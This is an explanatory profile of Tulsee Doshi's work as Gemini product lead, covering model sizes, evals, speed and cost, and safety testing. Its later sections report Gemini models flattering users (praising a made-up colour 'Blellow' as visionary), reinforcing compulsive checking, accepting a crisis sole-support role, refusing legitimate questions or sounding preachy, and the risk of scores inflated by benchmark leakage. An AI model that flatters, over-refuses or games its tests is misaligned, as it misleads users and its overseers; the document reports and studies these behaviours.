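# Tulsee Doshi as product lead for Google's Gemini models

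## Doshi's job and the Gemini launches

Tulsee Doshi is the head of product for Gemini, Google's family of AI models, which the company uses in its search engine, chatbot and programming tools. She works at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Since Gemini 2.0 came out in December 2024, she has regularly explained new models on Google's podcast and blog, in the press, and around I/O, Google's annual developer conference.

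Google's author page, *Tulsee Doshi*, gives her title as Senior Director and Head of Product for the Gemini Model. Mark Sullivan, who interviewed her in May 2026, called her "product VP" in Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026). Vice president would be a higher rank, and the title is probably a slip. The podcast host Nathan Labenz introduced her as a senior director the same month in Cognitive Revolution's *The Model Eats the Scaffolding* (2026). The trade news site Help Net Security still used that title in September, in *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models*.

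Before Gemini, Doshi spent five years as head of product for Responsible AI at Google, where her job was to make the company's products fairer and safer. She has a bachelor's degree in symbolic systems and a master's in computer science, both from Stanford. Interviewers still ask her about safety. Sullivan's first question, for example, was about the tension between safety and product quality.

Product work on a model includes deciding how many sizes to offer, who each size is for, what to call them, and how much speed to give up for better answers, all of which Doshi discussed with Labenz. She also has to think about when research is ready to become something people can use, and who would need it. In 2025 Google had shown an experimental Gemini that generated text by diffusion, which means refining a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. When Labenz asked what had happened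 to it, Doshi said that it was very fast and that the researchers were still getting good results, but that Google was still working out where it would be most useful, given that its smallest regular model was already extremely fast.

Doshi describes herself as being on "the product side," and other people lead the research. Until August 2026 the technical co-leads of Gemini were Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Oriol Vinyals, and Koray Kavukcuoglu was the laboratory's chief technology officer. Doshi told Labenz that she submits little code, most of it written by Google's own AI coding tool, and that she has started using the model to make slide decks from her spoken thoughts. She told Sullivan about one such deck, prepared after Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, asked her for an update on the newest model's metrics. She had a Gemini agent collect the numbers, then checked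 them all by hand before sending them.

Safety is also a separate job. Doshi told Labenz about "our lead for safety and alignment," whose name the automatic transcript gives as "Anka." This is almost certainly Anca Dragan, whose faculty page Labenz linked in the show notes. Doshi said Dragan ran a set of ablations (experiments that change or remove one ingredient of a model to see what difference it makes) from her phone. Security has its own lead, Raluca Ada Popa. When Doshi says that "we" have extensive safety evaluations, she is describing work that colleagues run. She presumably has a say in what happens with the results, but she doesn't design the tests.

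### The Gemini family

Google sells Gemini models in three sizes. Pro is the most capable, Flash is faster and cheaper, and Flash-Lite is the fastest and cheapest of all. Deep Think is a mode, not a size: the model spends more computation on reasoning before it answers. (Google also uses "Pro" and "Ultra" as names for its paid subscriptions, which is confusing, because a Pro subscriber may well be using a Flash model.)

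The first generation of Gemini included a larger model called Ultra, and Labenz asked why Google had stopped offering one that size when customers seemed willing to pay for the best model. Doshi agreed that some are, but said people using search or the Gemini app will not wait. When her colleagues tried slower versions in live experiments, usage suffered "even if the model is hugely better from a quality perspective." That demand for speed is also why Google added Flash-Lite. Her colleague Logan Kilpatrick, also in the interview, said the Pro models have kept growing anyway and that the names are ultimately marketing. Doshi said the team has discussed using the Ultra name almost every time it has scaled up, and that one concern is keeping names consistent for users across series.

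Doshi said that Google uses distillation, training Flash to imitate the larger Pro model and Flash-Lite to imitate the larger Flash. The team also takes a training recipe that worked for Flash and scales it up to Pro.

Each model also has a generation number, but a higher number does not mean a bigger model. Google announced the 3.5 series in May 2026 and started with Flash. According to Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and Cyber Variant*, published in September, Google had released a new Flash model every three weeks since late July, while customers were still waiting for the 3.5 Pro announced in May. By then Google was calling 3.8 its best reasoning and coding model yet. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* lists an introductory price of $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Google tuned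 the Cyber variant to find and fix security flaws and released it only to defenders it trusts. For the Gemini 4 generation, Google switched to the names of chemical elements, Argon and Carbon.

The same model then goes into many products. Google put Gemini 3 into AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of its search engine, on launch day, and Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* called this shipping "at the scale of Google." Doshi gave Labenz a longer list for 3.5 Flash: the Gemini app, AI Mode, the coding tool Antigravity, the developer site AI Studio and a personal agent called Spark. These products have very different users, and Kilpatrick said launching had become harder because one model now has to suit them all at once.

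Doshi described a cycle in which her team trains a model and hands it to the product teams. When the product teams find places where the model fails, they first try changing the prompt, the instructions given to the model. They send the failures they cannot fix this way back to the model team as new tests and training data for the next version. Many of the products now share an agent harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Google trains its models together with this harness, though Doshi said the models also have to work in harnesses that outside customers build.

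Doshi's work affects many people who never chose a model. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, and Google Search has far more.

### Public appearances

Doshi's interviews cluster around launches. The earliest of these was on Release Notes, a Google podcast hosted by Kilpatrick, and Google advertised the episode in *Listen to a deep dive conversation about Gemini 2.0* (2024). She returned in May 2025 with Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, for the episode in Google's *Listen to a podcast recap of everything we announced at I/O*. Outside shows have also interviewed her. She and Kilpatrick spoke to the technology show TBPN at I/O, and TBPN Digest's *Google IO 2025* (2025) summarizes the interview. That August, she and her colleague Madhavi Bhat discussed topics including bias and safety in Superhuman AI's *Google Gemini and the Future of AI* (2025). In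 AI Inside's *Google DeepMind's Tulsee Doshi* (2026), she discussed how people were actually using Gemini 3 and Deep Think.

| Date | Model or subject | Venue | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2024 | Gemini 2.0 | Release Notes (Google) | Company podcast |
| March 28, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | Release Notes | Company podcast |
| May 20, 2025 | Gemini 2.5, AI Mode | TBPN at I/O 2025 (TBPN Digest) | Outside interview, with Kilpatrick |
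| May 2025 | I/O 2025, including 2.5 Pro Deep Think | Release Notes (Google) | Company podcast, with Woodward |
| June 2025 | Gemini models | Stack Overflow podcast | Outside podcast for programmers |
| August 19, 2025 | Gemini, bias and safety | Superhuman AI | Outside podcast, with Bhat |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Google's launch of the model | Company launch |
| January 17, 2026 | Gemini 3, Deep Think | AI Inside | Outside podcast |
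| May 15, 2026 (recorded) | Gemini 3.5 Flash, before I/O 2026 | Cognitive Revolution | Outside podcast at Google's offices, with Kilpatrick |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.5, during I/O week | Fast Company Middle East | Press interview |
| September 2, 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash and Flash Cyber | Google's blog (Google) | Written announcement |

The last row is a written post rather than a conversation. Google features it on Doshi's author page, and Help Net Security attributed the post's explanation of the model's gains to Doshi and Popa. The date comes from Android Authority's *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity* (2026).

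No known post or interview shows Doshi presenting a Gemini 4 model. Kavukcuoglu signed all four of the main announcements. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the first model on September 30, and a second announcement opened it to developers and consumers on October 13. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a stronger model on October 28, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its release on November 10. In late November, Google still featured the 3.8 Flash post on Doshi's page.

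The signatures are weak evidence about Doshi's job. Kavukcuoglu also signed the Gemini 3.5 announcement in May 2026, according to the index of Google's Japanese blog, and Doshi was giving interviews about 3.5 Flash that month. The missing interviews are a bit more surprising, but two months is a short time, and an executive can be busy with a launch without talking about it in public.

### The August 2026 reorganization

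Doshi's superiors and peers changed between the 3.5 launch and Gemini 4. On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory and now reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams.

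Dean left the same day to start a company. Pichai's message named one colleague who was joining Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat. But Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that the startup's website listed four founders, including Vinyals, so Gemini lost both of its technical co-leads at once.

Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned Doshi, and her job seems to have stayed the same. Help Net Security gave her the old title a month later, and Google still had it on her author page in late November. But the executive who had asked her for metrics in May no longer ran the laboratory, and the two most senior engineers on the model were gone. The model and the app now had the same boss, who also signed the launch posts. Google has not announced any change to Doshi's duties.

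### Launch interviews as evidence

Nearly everything public about how Doshi works comes from Doshi herself, usually speaking for Google around a launch, when the company most wants people to try a new model. The host of Release Notes is a colleague. Outside hosts are freer to question her, but the setting can still be friendly. Labenz recorded his interview at Google headquarters days before I/O, and told listeners that his brother worked at Google and was giving one of the keynotes.

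Labenz, an outside host, raised the awkward point that Gemini's built-in knowledge ended in January 2025, well over a year earlier. Kilpatrick joked about classing this as a bug. Doshi said that a newer cutoff was important and "on our radar," then moved on to how well the model searches the web. Her answer was reasonable, since a model that searches well needs less built-in knowledge, but she didn't explain why the cutoff was so old.

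Doshi's statements deserve more weight when people outside Google can check them. She told Labenz that Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, had measured 3.5 Flash at about 280 tokens per second, a figure anyone could look up. Outsiders can't check her claim that users turned away from slower models in live experiments, but it is fairly believable because it amounts to admitting that Google does not always give people its best answers. Her remarks about plans and about the quality of a new model deserve more suspicion. In May she presented 3.5 Flash as the start of a series, and nearly four months later the Pro model had still not arrived.

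Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before it published the model card, which describes the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. For a while, the public had little to check the company's launch statements against.

The automatic transcript of the Cognitive Revolution episode misspells Doshi's name and credits Kilpatrick with some questions that Labenz clearly asked. The Fast Company interview has visible cuts. A single odd phrase in either source is therefore weak evidence of what Doshi thinks. Readers can also easily confuse Kilpatrick with Doshi, since the two often appear together and agree about most things. Kilpatrick said "The model eats the scaffolding," the line that gave Labenz's episode its title.

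## How Doshi says capabilities are chosen and tested

Doshi's product team decides what the next Gemini model should be good at, largely by choosing tests. In the Stack Overflow podcast episode *Better vibes and vibe coding with Gemini 2.5*, she said that one of the most valuable things she can bring the team is the right evals. An eval is a test of a model's abilities, usually a set of tasks and a way to score the answers. Researchers can "hill climb" on an eval by changing the model a little at a time and keeping the changes that raise the score, so the choice of eval largely determines which capability they improve. If Google had no test for following a long list of instructions, for example, nobody could tell whether a change had made the model better or worse at it.

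### From checkpoint to next version

On Cognitive Revolution, Doshi described a loop that starts with a checkpoint, a version of a model saved during development. When her team likes a checkpoint, developers inside Google try it, and then product teams build it into a product. She said people start finding the rough edges only once the model is running there.

Changing the prompt, the first remedy, can be surprisingly effective. Kilpatrick's example was Audio Overviews, a feature of Google's research tool NotebookLM that turns documents into a spoken conversation. The coherence of the dialogue amazed people, and Kilpatrick said it came from ordinary Gemini with very good prompts. Product teams also run live experiments, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their behavior with everyone else's.

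The remaining failures go back to the model team as evals and data. Suppose AI Mode keeps giving out-of-date opening hours for shops. The product team tells the model to search before answering, but it still sometimes answers from memory. The team then collects the questions the model got wrong. Some become a test for the next version, and others become training examples in which the model searches at the right moment.

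Google can use this feedback without training a whole new model, which is why new versions can come out so often. Doshi told Stack Overflow that her team can improve the model during pre-training (which produces the base model), post-training (which refines it), or inference (when the model is answering).

Feedback also comes from people outside Google. In a live audio discussion on X in June 2025, Doshi said that Gemini had become better at using tools from one preview (a released model that Google still expects to change) to the next because her team had watched how it used them in third-party coding programs. The programmer Simon Willison posted a machine transcript of the discussion, which included four of her colleagues, under the name simonw (2025). On AI Inside, she discussed the surprising discovery, also from feedback, that Deep Think, which people associate with academic research,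 is very good at creative writing too.

The loop has two weak points. One is that the same failures supply both the tests and the training data. If a question ends up in both, the model can raise its score by learning that answer without getting better at anything else. Kilpatrick raised this danger for public benchmarks in thetranscriptdesk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, warning that a team might even leak benchmark data into training. Google presumably keeps the two sets apart, but Doshi did not tell Labenz how. The other weak point is that someone has to notice a failure before reporting it, and while everyone notices a slow answer, a wrong answer that sounds right may go unreported.

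### Benchmarks and vibe checks

The March 2025 Release Notes episode from Google, *Launching Gemini 2.5*, has a chapter called "Academic evals vs. vibe checks." An academic benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, such as GPQA Diamond, which covers advanced science. In a vibe check, people use the model and judge how it feels. Doshi told Stack Overflow that work on thinking models first focused on academic benchmarks, and that for Gemini 2.5 her team also worked on user preferences and "vibes" to make the model enjoyable to use.

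Benchmarks are repeatable, and anyone can use them to compare two models, but they become less useful once models score too well for the tests to separate them. Melvin Johnson, an engineer who works on post-training, said in the June discussion that many of the evals the team had been tracking were saturated in this way. Benchmarks also leave some qualities unmeasured. Anca Dragan, the safety lead, said that Google had no public benchmark for how well a model works with a person. She had told 2.5 Pro, as a joke, that she had saved a toaster instead of two cows. Earlier models mostly called this ridiculous or offered sympathy, but 2.5 Pro went on a rant about the toaster as the pinnacle of breakfast civilization, then told her to go and enjoy a slice of toast.

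No multiple-choice test would have revealed this, but it is a single answer, judged by someone who helped make the model. Vibe checks are especially bad at finding rare failures. If a model goes badly wrong once in 200 conversations and a tester tries 50, the tester has a 78% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into Elo ratings like those in chess. This is roughly a vibe check with a very large number of testers. People may vote for answers that flatter them, and Google tests its checkpoints for sycophancy separately.

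Doshi pointed out that SWE-bench, which sets programming tasks, scores the model and its agent harness together. When Google launched 2.5 Pro, it reported a SWE-bench result from what it called a "custom agent setup." *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Google gave no details of this setup, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the score came from the model.

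Doshi also said that her team evaluates reasoning, code and factual accuracy, and that raising one metric involves trade-offs with others. Choosing which checkpoint to release is therefore a judgment about priorities, and she gave no formula for it.

### Quality, speed and cost

Doshi's stated goal is for every Gemini model to be on the "Pareto frontier" of cost and quality. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both cheaper and better. Small, cheap models and large, expensive ones can both be on it, so the goal justifies selling several sizes. With 2.5 Flash, Google also let developers turn thinking off or cap how much the model thinks, so they can trade quality against cost within a single model.

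Speed gets extra weight because slower models did worse in the live experiments in Search and the Gemini app. Doshi gave no figures for how much slower they were or how much worse they did.

Doshi says 3.5 Flash generates about 280 tokens per second, about three times as fast as other large models, which puts the others at roughly 93. At those speeds, an answer of 2,800 tokens, or around 2,000 words, takes 10 seconds on 3.5 Flash and 30 seconds on the others. Twenty extra seconds is a very long time for someone using a search engine. For an agent that writes 40 such passages in a row, the extra time adds up to more than 13 minutes.

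Google's newer large models are also much slower than 3.5 Flash. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports measurements of Carbon and Neon, a model Google released in November.

| Model | Tokens per second | Time for 2,800 tokens | Source of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | about 280 | 10 seconds | Doshi on Cognitive Revolution |
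| Other large models, May 2026 | about 93 | 30 seconds | Doshi's "three times" |
| Gemini 4 Neon | about 110 | 25 seconds | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 57 | 49 seconds | Artificial Analysis |

These times leave out the thinking a model does before it answers. If 3.5 Flash wrote 5,600 tokens of thought first, it would also take 30 seconds, as long as a slower model that answered straight away. Models differ a lot in how much thinking they do. When Gemini 4 Argon came out, Artificial Analysis found that it used about 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the same overall score.

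The live experiments are a good reason to make Flash and Flash-Lite but a weaker reason not to make an Ultra, since Google could keep a slow model out of Search and sell it to people willing to wait. Doshi conceded that some users will pay for quality, but most of her answer was about the demand for fast, cheap models. Google had also raised expectations of a bigger model. In the June 2025 discussion, Kilpatrick read out a line from the company's announcement about "scaling beyond Pro in the near future," and 11 months later Labenz was still asking where that model was.

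Labenz also asked whether Google had a larger model that it used only for training the smaller ones. Doshi explained how Pro influences Flash but neither confirmed nor denied that Google had a model larger than Pro. She mentioned a system, already in use inside Google and available as an early preview in Antigravity, that uses a group of sub-agents to complete tasks. Like Deep Think, it gets better results by using more computation on each task, so Google can offer those results without adding a fourth model size.

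### Training with the harness

Google trains its models inside the same agent harness that its products use, so the training conditions resemble those the models will later run in. Doshi said this also makes it easier to debug problems and collect data. In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick said that Search, the Gemini app, Google Cloud and AI Studio share the Antigravity harness, so an improvement made for one product can help the others.

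The danger is that the model becomes good at using one set of tools in one way. Labenz worried that customers would be locked into a single company's software. Doshi's answer was "harness diversity," which means training Gemini to handle different tools and different ways of organizing a task. She had described something similar a year earlier, when she told Stack Overflow that Google trains its models both with and without tools switched on. Google also avoids fixed rules for when to use a tool, because a rule that helps in one case can cause a pointless search in another.

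Doshi offered no evidence of how well harness diversity works. Kilpatrick called for a "harness bench," a benchmark that would run the same model in many harnesses, and said he didn't know whether one existed. The main outside scores don't measure this either. Artificial Analysis tested Neon as a coding agent in Google's Antigravity and Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code. That is a fair way to compare products, but a company that has built its own harness around Gemini learns little from it.

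The harness also affects what the model reads. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Labenz asked why Gemini's had stopped growing at a million tokens. Doshi said that people want a lot of context, but that much of what a model could read is "distracting" and makes it worse at the task. She would rather have the system find the relevant parts and compact the rest, so that a model can use a huge code base through a fairly small window. Larger windows also cost more, and she said many customers choose smaller ones for that reason.

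Giving the model only the relevant parts is sensible, but something has to choose them, and if it leaves out the one file that matters, the model may never receive any sign that the file exists. The preference for small windows also partly reflects the expense of large ones. Kilpatrick said that a single million-token request can cost a few dollars and takes a huge amount of computing power, and that he hoped a research breakthrough would make longer windows affordable. If that happens, the preference may not last.

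### Launch claims and the scores behind them

In Google's *Listen to our podcast episode all about Gemini 2.5* (2025), Doshi said of Gemini 2.5 Pro, "It is the best model we've ever built." This claim is not very informative, because companies seldom release a flagship that is worse than the last one. She also called it one of the best models in the industry, which outsiders could check, and Chatbot Arena results supported her. 2.5 Pro ranked first with a rating of 1437, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1406. That 31-point lead is small. Under the standard Elo formula, it means voters would prefer Gemini's answer about 54% of the time.

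Doshi made a bolder claim for Gemini 3 in November 2025. *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained* (Smith, 2025) quoted her as seeing a "massive jump in reasoning" and listed the launch scores. Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1501 on LMArena and scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond. It also scored 23.4% on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 37.5% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields. GPT-5 Pro held the previous high on that exam, 31.64%.

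These scores put Gemini 3 at or near the top of the field, but they don't show how big a jump it was from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Smith's article, the comparisons with 2.5 Pro come from companies that were adding Gemini 3 to their programming tools. GitHub found it 35% more accurate at solving software problems, and JetBrains found that it solved over 50% more benchmark tasks. So the improvement was large, at least in programming. Doshi also said that the model answered with a depth and nuance that Google hadn't seen before, but this is a vibe check that nobody outside the company can repeat.

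### Leading with Flash

By the summer of 2026 Google had lost the lead. It had started the 3.5 series with Flash in May, which Labenz treated as a strategy of offering value for money while Anthropic and OpenAI competed to have the most capable model. But Google had also said it expected to release 3.5 Pro by mid-July, and Southern (2026) pointed out in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* that it had missed that date.

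Bloomberg reported on July 16 that the model was months behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026). A fuller Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), adds that Google was trying to improve the model's programming and had updated the training data in late June, with disappointing results. Bloomberg's sources also blamed the number of stakeholders and products that Google has to consider before a release. This is a drawback of Doshi's loop, since Google also has to satisfy each product team that can report a failure. Google replied that it was shipping a range of models quickly and keeping them cost-effective.

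Google released Flash before Pro, which was unusual. In June 2025 Johnson had said that the team generally released Pro first and then used it to improve Flash. Starting with Flash was at least feasible, since the team also applies training recipes from Flash to Pro. But many people had expected 3.5 Pro at the May conference, and Google probably led with Flash partly because that was the model it had ready.

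When Argon came out on September 30, Artificial Analysis scored it 53 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That was 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23 above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's last model larger than Flash. The cheaper Flash therefore scored 11 points higher than the older, more expensive Pro, which supports what Doshi says about Flash. But GPT-6 Astra also scored 53, so a customer who wanted the best model had good reason to leave Google.

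Programmers were the customers most likely to do so. Hsiao (2026), in *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delay deepens doubts over its standing*, reported that the delay was strengthening a view among investors and Google's own researchers that the company was falling behind in writing software. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* likewise described Google as having fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Doshi's evidence that users are impatient comes from Search and the Gemini app, so it is of little use for judging what a company wants when it gives an agent a programming job and checks back half an hour later.

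Google caught up by releasing larger models. In *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, Mills (2026) described Argon as ending a long gap at the top of the company's lineup, though at first only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it. Four weeks later, Carbon took first place on a new version of the index but did not lead in coding or office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon soon lost first place, and on November 18 Neon scored 61, one point above Carbon, and ranked third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

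Neon also did well at programming, the weakness that had delayed 3.5 Pro. As a coding agent it scored 59, against 58 for both Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. A one-point lead means little, but Neon was much cheaper. Artificial Analysis put its average cost at $6.86 per task, compared with $15.47 for Fable 5.2 and $12.61 for Opus 5.5. Doshi had said Google was aiming for value for money. But Neon's list price per token is four times the introductory price of 3.8 Flash, and it takes about 21 minutes to finish an average task on the Intelligence Index.

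## How Doshi describes safety and model behaviour

When Sullivan asked about the tension between safety and product quality in May 2026, Doshi described a range of responses to sensitive questions. At one end, Gemini doesn't answer, perhaps because Google doesn't want it to discuss the topic. Doshi calls how often this happens the "blank response rate." At the other end, Gemini's answer "maybe goes too far," and in between it answers with nuance. She told Fast Company Middle East that her team is always trying to find the right balance.

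Suppose a parent writes that their teenager has been depressed, and asks which medicines in the house would be dangerous in an overdose. If the model declines, the parent is no better off. A nuanced answer would explain which common medicines to lock up, suggest keeping only small packs at home, and say when to call a poison center. Giving the lethal dose of each drug would go too far, because the parent doesn't need it and the message may not have come from a parent.

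The model can't check who is asking, so reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Suppose 980 of 1,000 such messages come from worried parents and 20 from people thinking of harming themselves. A cautious model might answer only 2 of the 20, but also refuse 300 of the parents. If Google made it more permissive, it might refuse only 30 parents but answer 12 of the 20. There is no formula for choosing between the two versions, because one bad answer can do more harm than hundreds of needless refusals.

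A new model can sometimes reduce both errors at once. For example, advice about locking up medicines is safe for nearly anyone who might ask, so a model that reliably gives it doesn't have to infer who is asking. Doshi says there is "always a trade-off," which is probably right for a given model.

### What happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), published a year earlier, is a good example of the trade-off. It reported that the model broke Google's content policies more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash did. The table shows those results alongside the ones in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the model card for the release that Doshi was promoting in May. All changes are in percentage points.

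| Google's automated test | 2.5 Flash preview vs. 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash stable vs. 2.0 Flash | 3.5 Flash vs. 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations, text | +4.1 | +8.7 | −3.9 |
| Policy violations, image prompts | +9.6 | +12.9 | 0 |
| Policy violations, several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 | −2.6 |
| Tone of refusals (higher is better) | +10.1 | +12.7 | +8.9 |
| Following instructions safely (higher is better) | +30.1 | +33.5 | Not reported |
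| Unjustified refusals | Not reported | Not reported | +0.8 |

The policies cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, child sexual abuse, dangerous content such as promoting suicide, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. On text prompts, the stable version of 2.5 Flash had a violation rate 8.7 percentage points higher than 2.0 Flash. Google didn't give the starting rates in the card, so readers can't tell whether violations rose slightly in relative terms or doubled.

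Early coverage used the preview's numbers. *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, an AiNews article, described a growing tension between following instructions and enforcing policy. An AI-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), noted that Google planned to open Gemini to children under 13, with parental controls. The stable version later did worse than the preview on all three violation tests.

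Google's explanation was that it had trained the 2.5 models to follow instructions better, and that they would now engage with prompts older models had wrongly refused. Its staff also read the flagged answers and found that they were overwhelmingly either false alarms or "not egregious," and that the real violations were mostly sexually suggestive or hateful passages users had explicitly asked for, often in creative work such as historical fiction. A novelist writing dialogue for a bigoted character might well prefer the newer model. Evaluators outside the development team, using prompts the developers hadn't seen, found about the same level of safety as in 2.0 Flash.

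This is a plausible defense, though all of these reviewers worked for Google, and the company didn't say how many of the flagged answers were false alarms. The numbers also fit Doshi's spectrum fairly well, since the model became more compliant and broke the rules more often. But the spectrum doesn't explain why Google listed 2.5 Flash's main safety limitation as that it could sound "preachy." The same model can be too strict with one person and too loose with another, and Google can't fix both problems by moving it along a single spectrum.

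The 2026 results are better. Text violations fell by 3.9 points in 3.5 Flash, after Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reported a fall of 3.1 points. Unjustified refusals changed by 0.8 points, which Google DeepMind marked "non-egregious," a label it uses for results that got worse. The model therefore probably refused slightly more legitimate questions, though this seems minor next to the fall in violations. Google changes its tests between model cards and warns against comparing results across them, so the three text results added together do not reliably show how 3.5 Flash compares with 2.0 Flash.

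### Sycophancy and other behavior tests

Doshi says her team now looks beyond what she calls "traditional harms." She told Cognitive Revolution that Google tests every checkpoint for sycophancy, problems in role play, and looping or "rabbit holing," in which the model gets stuck on something. The team compares the results from launch to launch. She said it does this because these traits matter more when people use Gemini for hours a day.

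None of these results appear in the 3.5 Flash model card. Outsiders have to take the comparisons on trust, or run their own.

Google said in November 2025 that Gemini 3 showed "reduced sycophancy," according to Goldman (2025) in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) provides the most detailed independent check. Keough, an unaffiliated researcher, wrote 350 prompts designed to elicit agreement or flattery and collected 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models. Another Gemini model scored each response from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastically validating something false or harmful). In one case, a user claimed to have invented a new color, "Blellow," and asked to hear that it was a breakthrough. The model called the user a visionary and brought up Leonardo da Vinci.

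Without any special instructions, the average score was 1.90 for Gemini 2.0, 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 and 2.01 for Gemini 3. Google's claim therefore holds against 2.5, but 2.5 was unusually bad, and Gemini 3 only returned to about the level of 2.0. Keough tested no Pro model from the 2.0 generation, so it is fairer to compare only the Flash models, which gives nearly the same result, with 1.86 for 2.0 and 2.08 for 3. The worst results came when users demanded praise for their intelligence or talent. On those prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.15 and the preview of Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.19, which is better but still a lot of flattery.

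One weakness of the study is that its main judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was also one of the models under test. Keough checked it against DeepSeek V3, a model from a Chinese company, which gave scores 0.34 points lower on average, so the Gemini judge was not lenient overall. The human check was weaker, because the five raters were Keough, three family members and one other acquaintance. The newsletter thezvi carried a report with similar findings, in which Gemini 3 got middling results on Spiral-Bench (a test of sycophancy and of reinforcing delusions) but flattered less than 2.5 Pro.

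Keough also found that nearly 19% of the responses counted as refusals even though they were substantially sycophantic. In these cases, the model declined the request while praising the person who made it, or there was nothing harmful to refuse. A test that only counts policy violations would miss most of these responses, which is a good reason for Doshi's team to test sycophancy separately.

The problem may be easy to fix. When Keough added a short instruction to put truth above agreement, the average across all the models fell from 2.21 to 1.16, a bigger drop than the one between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. Google could presumably add a similar instruction by default. But every prompt in the study was designed to trap the model, so the results don't show how the instruction would affect ordinary conversations, where it might make the model needlessly argumentative.

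Keough collected the responses between October 2025 and January 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists many newer models, including 3.5 Flash, 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, and these results may not apply to them. *Findings from an independent multi-turn capture-risk evaluation*, posted on Google's developer forum, does include 3.5 Flash. The researcher ran 14 short scenarios on eight models from three companies. All eight reinforced a user's compulsive checking in one scenario, and seven accepted the role of a person's only support in a crisis. Both Gemini and its competitors showed these kinds of problems, which Doshi's argument about long hours of use would predict.

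### Agents and trust

An agent can do damage without saying anything offensive. For example, if someone asks it to cancel the meeting with Sam and there are two Sams, it can cancel the wrong one. Doshi told Sullivan that Google now tests for agent safety and builds guardrails and "verifications" into its products. She also said that Gemini needs a different persona when it acts for people. She asked, but did not answer in the published interview, how it should help users clarify what they want and how to put the right limits on its actions.

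Agents fall on a similar spectrum. One that asks for confirmation at every step is of little use, while one that never asks will eventually make a mistake such as emailing the wrong person. Speed makes it harder to find a balance. Doshi told Cognitive Revolution that 3.5 Flash is so fast in Antigravity that sometimes "by the time I want to cancel, it's too late." She meant this as praise, but it also implies that a cancel button is a poor guardrail for a fast agent, and that any check on a serious action has to come before the agent takes it.

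Sullivan worried about staking a professional reputation on an AI tool that then fails. Doshi replied that she had checked by hand every number in a slide deck she had asked Spark to make for Hassabis. "It was correct, for what it's worth," she said, adding that people start to trust the model after doing this a few times.

Checking everything was sensible, but a few correct decks are weak evidence that Spark is reliable. If Spark made a mistake in one deck out of ten, it would still have a 73% chance of producing three correct decks in a row. It would take 59 correct decks in a row to be 95% confident that Spark gets fewer than one in 20 wrong. Checking the numbers also doesn't reveal what Spark left out.

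Doshi was also unusually good at checking the agent's work, because she knew the metrics and where to find them. Later in the interview she talked about bringing her mother and sister into the agentic era in a way that is "safe and trustworthy." Most people in their position won't check an agent's work line by line, and they would lose the time savings if they did. Their trust has to come mainly from guardrails and Google's own testing.

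### Gemini as a "collaborator"

Labenz suggested to Doshi and Kilpatrick that some people at Anthropic treat their model Claude almost as a being, while OpenAI treats its models more like tools. He asked which was closer to the culture at Google, and whether people there wanted Gemini to push back. Doshi said that views vary even within Google DeepMind, but that the team has a strong point of view on how Gemini should behave. They often use the word "collaborator," according to the machine-made transcript.

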